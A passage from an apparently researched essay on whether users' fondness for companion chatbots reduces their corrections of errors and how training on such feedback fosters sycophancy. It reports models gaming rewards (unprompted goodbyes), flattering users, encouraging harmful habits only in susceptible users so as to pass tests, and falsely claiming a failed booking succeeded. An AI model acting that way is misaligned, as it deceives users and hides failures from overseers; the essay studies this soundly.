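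Nguyen and colleagues found such complaints on a smaller scale. In eight of the transcripts they studied, users became upset or hostile a total of 42 times when the chatbot stepped out of its expected role. When one man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, it asked his name, and he demanded that it "pretend" to be human for once. The annotators' instructions for this category excluded ordinary dissatisfaction with factual errors, and none of the 14 behaviours was correcting the chatbot. If the couscous host had told her companion that couscous contains wheat, the counts would not have included her correction.

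These reactions fit expectancy violation theory, since users who value a chatbot for its warmth are quick to object when it turns cold. The protests do not show whether users object as readily when the chatbot is warm but mistaken.

### Did the bond cause the deference?

Even if attached users turned out to accept more wrong answers, the attachment might not be the cause, because people who choose companion chatbots may already trust AI more. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 heavy users of Replika and 101 heavy users of ChatGPT. The Replika users generally viewed AI more positively, while the ChatGPT users were more cautious. The Replika users were also older, averaging 39 years against 32. A study that compared the two groups could find more trust among Replika users even if their bonds had no effect on it.

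People who didn't choose their chatbot also differ from one another. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, participants who wanted company more at the start tended to later attribute more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). In Kirk and colleagues' pre-trial survey, heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have used it for company or emotional support. Their habit of relying on AI for other things could explain some of their trust in it.

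Users who find a companion chatbot's mistakes intolerable are likely to delete the app, so a survey of long-term users will mostly miss them. The remaining users may look forgiving only because the less forgiving ones have left. Manoli and colleagues recruited partly through online groups for users of each chatbot, and people who have given up on a chatbot are unlikely to be in its group.

Trust may also come before attachment. One man in the donated transcripts asked a character called Psychologist for help with stress, found its advice useful and said he would return. If many attachments begin this way, attached users will defer more than others because good experiences led them both to trust the chatbot and to grow fond of it. Fang and colleagues found that participants who trusted ChatGPT more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, but their analysis was exploratory and they had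 not assigned participants' levels of trust, so the result is equally compatible with dependence producing trust.

The chatbot may also become more agreeable as a person uses it. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State (2025) collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 people and tested how that history affected the answers of five models. The history made four of the five more agreeable, according to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*. The largest increases came from a short profile of the user stored in the model's memory, which raised agreement by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added text had nothing to do with a real user.

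Deference is hard to measure from transcripts because agreement also depends on how often the chatbot contradicts the user. Suppose that in the first week a chatbot contradicts its user in 20 of every 100 exchanges and she gives way in half of those, so they end up agreeing in 90. A few months later it contradicts her in only 10 and she still gives way in half, so they agree in 95. She is no more deferential than before, but she has half as many contradictions to resist. A researcher who counted only agreements, or only her corrections of the chatbot, would conclude that she had become more compliant.

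An agreeable chatbot can also repeat a user's own mistakes back to her. If the host had said she thought couscous was safe for her guest, a chatbot that mirrored her view would have confirmed it. She would then have served the couscous without deferring to anyone. The models in Jain and Park's study answered requests for personal advice and questions about politics, so the results may not apply to simple facts about food. But the results show that a long history can make a chatbot more agreeable without changing how its user feels about it.

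In Kirk and colleagues' trial, half of the participants used a model that remembered earlier conversations. Participants clearly noticed the memory, but it had little effect on their attachment. A memory feature might therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic without making people much fonder of it. If so, differences between users with and without the feature would reflect the chatbot's behaviour more than the effects of a bond.

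To test whether attachment itself makes people defer to a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign some people to use a friendly chatbot for a month and others to use it for the first time on the last day. Both groups would then ask it the same factual questions and receive identical answers in the same friendly tone, a few of them false. Because the session would be the same for everyone, any difference in how many false answers people accepted would have to come from the month before. That difference could reflect a month of good answers as well as affection, so a third group should spend the month with an equally accurate but impersonal version.

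## Do people tell a chatbot, or its maker, that it was wrong?

A user who spots a chatbot's mistake may say nothing about it. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether people are too polite to criticise a machine. More recently, researchers who want to train models on users' feedback have asked why they get so little of it. The reasons users give have little to do with politeness.

### Rating a computer to its face

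Most dinner guests judge a meal more kindly when the cook asks about it than when someone else does. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people show computers the same tact. Heyselaar (2023) repeated their procedure, and so describes it in detail, in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

A desktop computer showed students 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It then gave them a 12-question test, told every student that they had got eight answers right, and displayed praise for its own teaching: "this computer performed extremely well". The students then rated the sessions on adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "warm". Ten gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

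Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who rated it on a different one. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. Nass and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke.

The result was striking because the first computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". It became a classic finding for the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines. If the theory is right, users may avoid criticizing a chatbot to spare its feelings, even when they are sure it has none.

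But the experiment had only ten people per group. The reported statistics imply a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6, so the true effect could have been moderate or implausibly large. The experiment suggests that people inflate a rating when the machine itself asks for it, but the students had no mistake to point out, so it doesn't show that people would let a false statement pass.

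### Later attempts

*Media Equation Revisited*, an experiment published in 2009, gave the idea some support. After a ten-minute conversation with Max, a life-sized animated character, 63 people rated him. Some answered questions from Max, some filled in a paper questionnaire in front of him, and some did so in another room. People rated Max more favourably when he asked the questions than when they used paper in the same room, but the difference was significant only for competence, not for friendliness or the other two qualities. If people were being polite, they should also have rated him more favourably when he asked the questions than when they used paper in another room, but there was no significant difference.

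In a study published in 2020, Leichtmann and Nitsch tested whether people rate a robot more favourably when it asks for the rating itself. They had 107 students at a German military university chat about colours for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet asked the students how much they had liked Pepper. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.05 when it asked them itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences was significant. If the students had been sparing Pepper's feelings, they should have rated it lower when the tablet asked than when Pepper did.

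The robot experiment could still have missed a moderate effect, because the 95% interval for the difference between Pepper and the other robot runs from slightly below zero to almost 0.9 standard deviations. The students also had little to be tactful about after a minute and a half of small talk.

Heyselaar's test was larger and stayed much closer to the original. She had 132 volunteers at a Dutch university take the same lesson and test on a desktop computer, which then praised its own performance. The average rating was 5.7 whether they rated the computer on that machine or on the one next door (p = .852), and the ratings varied by about the same amount in both groups. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.37 to 0.31 standard deviations, which rules out an effect close to the original's size but not a small amount of politeness.

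Heyselaar herself raises the objection that people now expect computers to share data. Participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the first would see what they told the second. Her two averages of 5.7 are indeed closer to the original "polite" score of 5.6 than to the franker 4.5. But the two groups of students were tested 30 years apart on different continents, and they may simply have had different opinions of the lesson.

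### Does politeness wear off with novelty?

Heyselaar thinks the original effect was real but depended on novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught, marked and congratulated them was strange, but by 2022 it was ordinary. She points to children who at first learned more from a robot tutor than from conventional teaching but lost that advantage within three weeks. She also cites people who chatted with the same chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable each time.

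If she is right, people might have been polite to ChatGPT when it appeared in 2022 and have become blunter since. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, instead predicts that people will treat language models socially, because these are still emerging and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. That prediction doesn't come from a test of politeness. Nobody seems to have repeated the same-machine test with a current language model.

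Heyselaar did not vary novelty, so her experiment can't show whether the effect faded or was never as large as it looked in groups of ten. The robot experiment counts against her novelty explanation. Only five of the 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, so Pepper must have been a novelty to most of them, yet they showed no clear sign of politeness.

A longer experiment suggests that social responses don't always fade. In *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011), 25 people aged 55 to 68, nearly all women, talked daily for six weeks to an animated exercise counsellor. At the end of each conversation, either the counsellor or a plain text screen asked how long they had walked the day before. A pedometer recorded their steps.

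People were more likely to turn up for a session after a day when they had walked a lot. Over the six weeks, this tendency faded with the text screen but grew with the counsellor. Those who answered the counsellor also reported their walking more accurately (a correlation of 0.75 with the pedometer, against 0.50 for text). Perhaps people who had walked little preferred avoiding the counsellor to lying to it. That would be a social response that deepens with acquaintance, but it concerns admitting one's own failings, and telling the counsellor about its failings might feel quite different.

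People seem to be less guarded with a machine than with a person. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), people tried harder to defer to or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 programming students two text-chat lessons, one presented as taught by a human and the other as taught by an AI. The same human taught both. Some students said they wrote more directly to the "AI", and some said the human's presence made them anxious about making mistakes or asking too many questions.

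So people are probably less tactful with a chatbot than with a human tutor. They may still be more tactful with a very friendly chatbot than with a neutral one, but neither of these experiments compared the two.

### When the chatbot hands out the questionnaire

Companies have begun using chatbots to collect customer reviews. Rotterdam School of Management (2024) describes experiments in which people watched a short film and reviewed it through either a chatbot or an ordinary form. The researchers also collected university students' course evaluations both ways. People gave higher ratings through a chatbot, partly because they enjoyed the exchange, and higher still when the chatbot was very human-like. The reviews they wrote through a chatbot were shorter and less helpful.

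Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues report in *The Rise of Robo-Reviews* that the boost was larger when the product or service was objectively poor. They argue that people adjust what they say to suit whoever is asking, and that they have more to adjust after a bad experience.

These people were rating a film or a course, not the chatbot's own work. If the same thing happens when a chatbot asks "Was my answer helpful?", the ratings of its worst answers would rise the most. A developer could check by comparing ratings the chatbot collects with ratings from a plain form.

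### Four conversations in a hundred

In everyday use, few people volunteer feedback on a chatbot's answers. Shi and colleagues built the WildFeedback dataset by automatically searching real ChatGPT conversations for messages in which users commented on an answer. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 38,992 of the 1.02 million conversations, slightly under 4%, contained any feedback. Much of it was as terse as "wrong".

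This figure is the share of conversations that contained feedback, not the share of mistakes that users corrected. Many of the other conversations may have contained no mistake, or none the user noticed, and some of the feedback wasn't about mistakes. If users noticed an error in one conversation in ten, they could have spoken up in as many as 38% of those cases. If they noticed an error in one conversation in four, the maximum is about 15%. The count also covers only what people typed, so it leaves out users who just pressed thumbs-down.

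Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities who used chatbots for work such as coding and research. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly wanted everyday help. The researchers identified four barriers to good feedback, each involving failures by both the user and the chatbot.

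| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common ground | Drifts away from the user's goal | Starts a new chat or gives up |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skims the answer instead of checking it |
| Communication | Apologises without asking what was wrong | Struggles to put the problem into words |
| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Types little more than "try again" |

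Participants repeatedly mentioned effort. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said, and another found it faster to fix a poor answer by hand than to keep explaining. Rephrasing a question can get the user a better answer without telling anyone that the first one was wrong. The host, for example, might ask for "a gluten-free side dish" instead of objecting to the couscous.

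Other participants doubted themselves or thought feedback was futile. One held back because "I'm also learning from its response". Another complained that the chatbot "apologized but repeats the same answer". A third said that once a task turned out to need seven attempts, "I probably won't even try anymore". Some less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

Sharma and colleagues quote no participant who mentions sparing the chatbot's feelings. One said of starting a new chat, "I usually yell at it three or four times first". Four of the 16 participants were uncomfortable with ChatGPT telling them what they wanted to hear, and one found its politeness "almost fake".

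However, people describing their coding tools are unlikely to say much about affection, and the interviewers weren't looking for it. Sharma and colleagues derived their barriers from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. None of these maxims concerns kindness, so a user who said nothing because correction felt rude would not fit neatly under any of the four headings.

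In a second study, the team made feedback easier to give. Twenty people each did two writing tasks, one with ordinary ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, a similar program with extra controls. Users could highlight a phrase and attach a comment, undo a step, compare two versions side by side, or open a panel with questions from the model about what was bothering them. They gave more frequent and better feedback with these tools, although the researchers had not changed the model's manner in the main chat.

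That supports the idea that effort keeps people quiet. But Sharma and colleagues counted any message that guided the next draft, including requests to shorten a section. People may make such requests freely while still hesitating to say that a fact is wrong.

### Checking without reporting

People may also stay silent because they never find the error. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave usable descriptions of whether and how they check its output, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, and 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know.

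The true rate of checking may be lower, because checking sounds responsible and about 450 people who knew of generative AI gave no usable answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of participants never opened an ordinary website.

People who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they had no time, or that they had come to trust the answers. One person wrote, "At first I would check the results of AI", and explained that long use had made them more trusting. They gave the chatbot's track record as the reason, though a researcher who saw only their behaviour might attribute it to a growing bond with the chatbot.

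Kelley and colleagues did not report how many people had ever told a chatbot or its maker about a mistake. They asked respondents to mark phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. People responded well to invitations to give feedback and poorly to reminders that AI makes mistakes. But marking an invitation as helpful takes only a second, so it is weak evidence that someone would stop in the middle of cooking to give feedback.

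### How much silence is left for affection to explain?

When users say nothing about a chatbot's error, it may mostly be because they didn't notice it, weren't sure it was an error, didn't want to make the effort, or thought speaking up would change nothing. These reasons apply whether or not a user is fond of the chatbot, so finding that fond users rarely complain does not by itself show that fondness keeps them quiet.

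Affection could explain very little of the silence and still cost a developer many reports. Suppose that 100 people notice an error by a neutral chatbot and 20 of them mention it. Another 100 notice the same error by a friendly chatbot and only 15 mention it. Of the 85 who stay silent with the friendly chatbot, 80 would probably have stayed silent anyway. Yet the developer has lost a quarter of the corrections. (What that loss does to a model depends on how the developer uses feedback in training.)

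Attachment could instead make users more willing to correct a chatbot. Someone who expects to use the same chatbot again has more reason to correct it than someone who doesn't, particularly if it remembers what she tells it.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned people to use a warm or neutral chatbot, or to use one for a long or short time, and then counted how often they corrected it or reported its errors. Yazan and colleagues came close. They varied warmth and recorded whether people messaged the chatbot, but a message could be a question or a correction. Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week study that varied how strongly a model encouraged users to form a relationship with it, but they didn't plant errors for people to find.

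A suitable experiment would combine the two approaches:

1. Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers give participants a general-knowledge quiz that includes the facts they will later use for planted errors. This shows which errors each person is able to recognise.
2. They randomly assign each person to a warm or a neutral chatbot, and to either a month of daily use or a single session. The chatbots give the same information in different tones.
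3. In the final session, everyone plans something practical, such as a dinner for a guest with coeliac disease. The chatbot makes several planted errors among many correct statements.
4. The researchers count corrections in the chat, including hints such as "Are you sure about the couscous?", and separately count presses of a report button.
5. At the end, half of each group rate the answers for the chatbot itself, and half rate them on a separate website that the chatbot can't read.
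6. Everyone then privately marks which answers they thought were wrong, and the researchers explain the errors.

Because the quiz measured people's knowledge before the experiment, the chatbot's tone can't have affected their scores. The researchers can therefore fairly compare how many people who knew the relevant fact spoke up in each group. Comparing only people who noticed an error could bias the result. If warmth makes careless readers miss errors, the people who still notice them in the warm group will be unusually careful, and perhaps unusually outspoken.

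Researchers could also make some errors obvious. If the dinner task includes a photograph of a couscous packet marked "contains wheat", nearly everyone will know that the chatbot is wrong. A difference in corrections would then be good evidence that people were reluctant to speak up, not that they failed to notice the error.

Comparing the two kinds of rating repeats the test by Nass and colleagues, with the chatbot's warmth as an added variable. Suppose people rate the warm chatbot 6.2 out of 7 when it asks them and 5.6 in private, and rate the neutral one 5.5 and 5.3. Politeness has then added 0.6 points to the warm chatbot's rating and 0.2 to the neutral one's, so warmth accounts for 0.4 points of politeness. The 0.3-point gap between the private ratings would show a separate effect, that people actually thought more highly of the warm chatbot's answers.

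Such an experiment needs many more people than the early ones had. If each person met one relevant error, it would need about 900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 20% to 15%. Showing each person several errors would reduce that number, but less than proportionally, because someone who corrects one error is likely to correct the next. Reports to the chatbot's maker are probably rarer than corrections. Detecting a fall in reports from 4% to 3% would take about 5,300 people per group, which is too many for most university laboratories but a small fraction of the users of any popular chatbot.

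## What happens when models are trained on feedback from people who like them?

Developers may use thousands of user reports of mistakes, along with thumbs-up clicks and heart emojis, to train the next version of a model. If people who like a chatbot notice fewer of its errors, or report fewer of those they notice, their feedback could make a less accurate model look like an improvement. Meta and OpenAI have both described models that learned to please users in unwanted ways, but neither company measured how fond those users were of the chatbot.

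### From a click to a new model

Developers collect feedback mainly by paying annotators to compare answers to the same question and by recording what ordinary users do, such as pressing thumbs-down, adding an emoji or carrying on the conversation. Most messages get no rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot received a "love" reaction (a heart emoji).

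The developer then trains a reward model to predict the feedback. For answers that annotators have compared in pairs, the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Here *a* is the first answer's score and *b* is the second's. Suppose the answer that praises the host and recommends couscous scores 1.2, and a plain warning about wheat scores 0.8. The reward model then predicts that people will prefer the couscous answer about 60% of the time.

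Because users click on single answers rather than comparing pairs, a reward model trained on clicks estimates the probability that an answer will get a particular reaction. Han and colleagues labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. If a developer trains a model to predict thumbs-down clicks in the same way, an error that nobody reported gets the same label as a correct answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) warns that a missing reaction doesn't show what the user thought, and that some kinds of answer attract more reactions than others.

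In the last stage, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers. With several rewards, a penalty for a false claim can outweigh the credit users gave for a compliment.

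### How a worse model can draw fewer complaints

The number of complaints a model receives depends on its users as well as its accuracy:

reports = errors × chance of noticing × chance of reporting once noticed

The figures below are invented. They compare a neutral model with a warm one over 1,000 conversations each.

| | Neutral model | Warm model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of noticing an error | 40% | 30% |
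| Chance of reporting a noticed error | 20% | 15% |
| Reports | 8 | about 7 |

The warm model makes 50% more errors but draws slightly fewer complaints, 6.75 per 1,000 conversations compared with 8. In 1,000 conversations, that difference could easily be due to chance. Over a million conversations with each model, it would be 6,750 complaints compared with 8,000, and a developer who relied on complaints would confidently choose the worse model.

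More generally, let *e* be the warm model's errors divided by the neutral model's, and let *n* and *r* be the same ratios for noticing and reporting. The worse model looks better when:

*e* > 1 and *e* × *n* × *r* < 1

In the example, *e* is 1.5 and the other two ratios are each 0.75, so their product is about 0.84. The warm model could make up to 177 errors and still draw fewer complaints than the neutral one.

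The evidence for the three ratios is uneven. Researchers found that models made more mistakes after being trained to write more warmly, so an *e* above 1 is realistic. The closest evidence on noticing comes from the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. At their model's baseline, about 65% of people rejected a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and 47% from the warm one, a ratio of roughly 0.7. If *n* were that low and *r* were 1, a warm model could make about 40% more errors without drawing more complaints. But that estimate is imprecise, and rejecting an answer isn't the same as noticing what is wrong with it. Nobody has measured *r* for warm and neutral chatbots, and it could be above 1 if errors disappoint fond users more.

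The noticing rate can also fall without any change in the users. Suppose the warm model makes the same 100 errors as the neutral one, plus 50 in which it agrees with something the user already wrongly believes. If users notice 40% of the shared errors and 10% of the extra ones, they notice 45 of the 150, or 30%, as in the table. But if they still report a fifth of what they notice, the warm model gets nine complaints and the neutral one gets eight. Extra errors alone can't reduce the number of complaints. That number falls only if users become less likely to notice or report the kinds of error that both models make, which fondness might cause.

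Positive feedback can reverse the ranking even if complaints go up. Say the neutral model gets 20 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, which is 71% positive, and the warm one gets 26 and 9, which is 74%. The developer now has more complaints to read, but the less accurate model has the higher approval rate. (These figures are invented too.)

Feedback can also make a model look much worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose user feedback suggested that 34% of its answers were good. Correcting for who had responded raised the estimate to 83%. According to the paper, people give feedback far more often when something has broken than when they are delighted. A developer can still tell which of two models is better if this bias distorts both figures equally, but the comparison becomes unreliable when one model's users are quicker to complain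 than the other's.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer rewards a model for writing messages that users love. They trained their reward model on a million messages, including 100,000 that had received a heart. The messages with hearts were typically encouraging, ended a conversation pleasantly, or gave facts that seemed correct. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, which gives companies a reason to want more hearts.

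They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. That weight was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" version and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one. All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
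| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is large in relative terms but amounts to only about 280 more hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores have meaning. A difference of 0.25 implies that the helpfulness model would rank the baseline's answer above the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

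The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in a way its developer didn't intend. Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

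But the goodbyes account for little of the gain. If 2.1% more messages contained "bye", and each was twice as likely as average to earn a heart, the heart rate would rise by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from a more positive and "bubbly" tone, which Han and colleagues found to be the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where bonds with a chatbot are most likely to form.

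Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It would probably give a high score to an answer that called the host thoughtful and wished her a lovely evening, even if the information about couscous was wrong. They don't report whether the heart-trained versions made more factual errors, so the experiment shows that users' affection can reward a particular manner of answering, but not that it made the model less accurate.

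### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had also changed the model's memory and its use of recent data. According to OpenAI, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

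OpenAI's usual tests gave little warning. The automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers thought that its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

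So user feedback affected this model twice, once as a reward in training and once as a reason to release it. A developer that removes thumbs-up clicks from training can still be misled by them when it chooses between finished models.

The case doesn't show how much the reward based on users' thumbs ratings mattered, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", but gave no figures. Users did still object, and OpenAI says it was monitoring their feedback, among other signals, when it realised within days that the model wasn't behaving as intended. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. People may enjoy flattering answers at first but tire of them within days.

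### People rate agreement highly

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on how people respond to sycophantic advice. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One dispute, for example, was adapted from a Reddit forum where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

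People rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In two experiments, they trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They were also more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

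In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the chatbot's tone and whether it agreed with the user. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on how people rated the reply's quality or on whether they would return. People gave higher ratings when the chatbot told them they were right, even though they had no history with it. Developers who train on such ratings could therefore produce a sycophantic model even if no user is attached to it.

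Agreement can make people trust a model less, as it did in *Flattering to Deceive* when the model went along with their false beliefs. Participants in that study were working on a task, while those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were judging their own conduct, which is much harder to check. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement with outright disapproval, so people's dislike of criticism may explain part of the difference in ratings. People have less reason to take offence at a factual correction, such as being told that couscous contains wheat, than at being told they owe someone an apology.

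Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. ("RLHF" stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training of this kind.) Take all the answers a model might give to a user who has stated a belief. If the answers that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than the others, a little training makes endorsement more common. For small amounts of training, the change is roughly:

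change in *p* ≈ *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *g*

Here *p* is the share of answers that endorse the belief, *s* is the strength of the training and *g* is the gap in average reward. With *p* at 0.5, *s* at 1 and *g* at 0.4, endorsement rises from 50% to about 60%. A gap of any size in favour of agreement raises endorsement, even if the training doesn't reward flattery as such. Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common in their computer experiments.

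### Ratings from people who were misled

The closest evidence from real ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic of its chatbot, Claude. The study used a program to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The program looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over a moral judgement or a personal decision to Claude. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

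A smaller set of conversations contained signs that a user had come to believe something false because of Claude, such as a conspiracy theory. Those conversations also had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was much lower when the user had gone against their own values on Claude's advice, for instance by sending a message Claude had written. These conversations often included signs of regret.

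We would expect this if users lowered their ratings only for errors they noticed. Someone who thanks Claude for revealing a conspiracy to her sees no error to report. But people chose whether to rate, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more accurate answer, or whether those who liked Claude most were the most forgiving.

### Which users the training learns from

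Ratings from a small group can matter if the model can recognise that group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some, whom the researchers described as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, gave good ratings when it encouraged the habit.

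Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because it behaved badly only with people who sounded susceptible.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and hit an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of travelling. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the data.

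These experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old, and the researchers built the bad ratings into the simulation. They show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them. If attached users do rate differently, a model could probably recognise many of them, because they tend to talk about themselves and their relationship with the chatbot.

Users who dislike a chatbot tend to leave, so they are missing from its feedback, as they are from surveys. Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy its warmth and half don't, and that 80% of the first half and 40% of the second stay after each update. If nobody new joins, the people who enjoy the warmth make up 67% of users after one update and 80% after two. A model trained on recent conversations would then learn mostly from theirs. Newcomers would slow this shift. No study has measured the shift in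 a real chatbot.

Meta has a commercial reason to use recent conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training on prompts from users of the latest version, rather than earlier ones, increased engagement depth by 10.6%. The team limited some imbalances, for example by drawing at least 10% of the sample from the beginning of conversations and capping the share from any one character.

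Continuing a conversation is a form of feedback, and accuracy is not the only reason people continue. In the chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), when either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, but rewarding a model for keeping people talking could easily favour such messages.

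### Other raters and checkable answers

Developers can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that users' clicks are only one of their signals. They also use paid raters, automated graders and tasks with answers that a program can check. Paid raters usually have no bond with the chatbot, and a grader with a reliable list of ingredients would mark the couscous answer wrong however kind it was. Williams and colleagues add that a model generally has no information about the individual annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its flattery to that person.

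One of Anthropic's tests supports this reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over users' judgements, and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the best answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting from more candidates neither increased nor substantially reduced the share of answers that took over the user's judgement, whereas raw thumbs-up rates would have suggested a clear preference for such answers. This reward model was therefore less biased than users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem.

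Paid raters have biases too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Their ratings also depend on what the developer asks them to judge. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators, but asked them to rank answers by how engaging they were. An annotator following that instruction could prefer the couscous answer without being fond of the model.

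Training on tasks with checkable answers helps most with mathematics, code and plain facts. It helps little with the personal questions that people often bring to companion chatbots. A model can also learn to be accurate when a test has a right answer while still being agreeable in all other cases.

Adding other signals doesn't prevent harm if users' ratings still carry enough weight. Han and colleagues gave hearts only 0.1 of a total weight of 1.1 in their moderate version, yet the tone changed and the goodbyes nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is also helpful enough, so that charm can't compensate for a bad answer. The equivalent for facts would be to count a user's thumbs-up only after a separate check has found the answer correct.

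### What the companies say now

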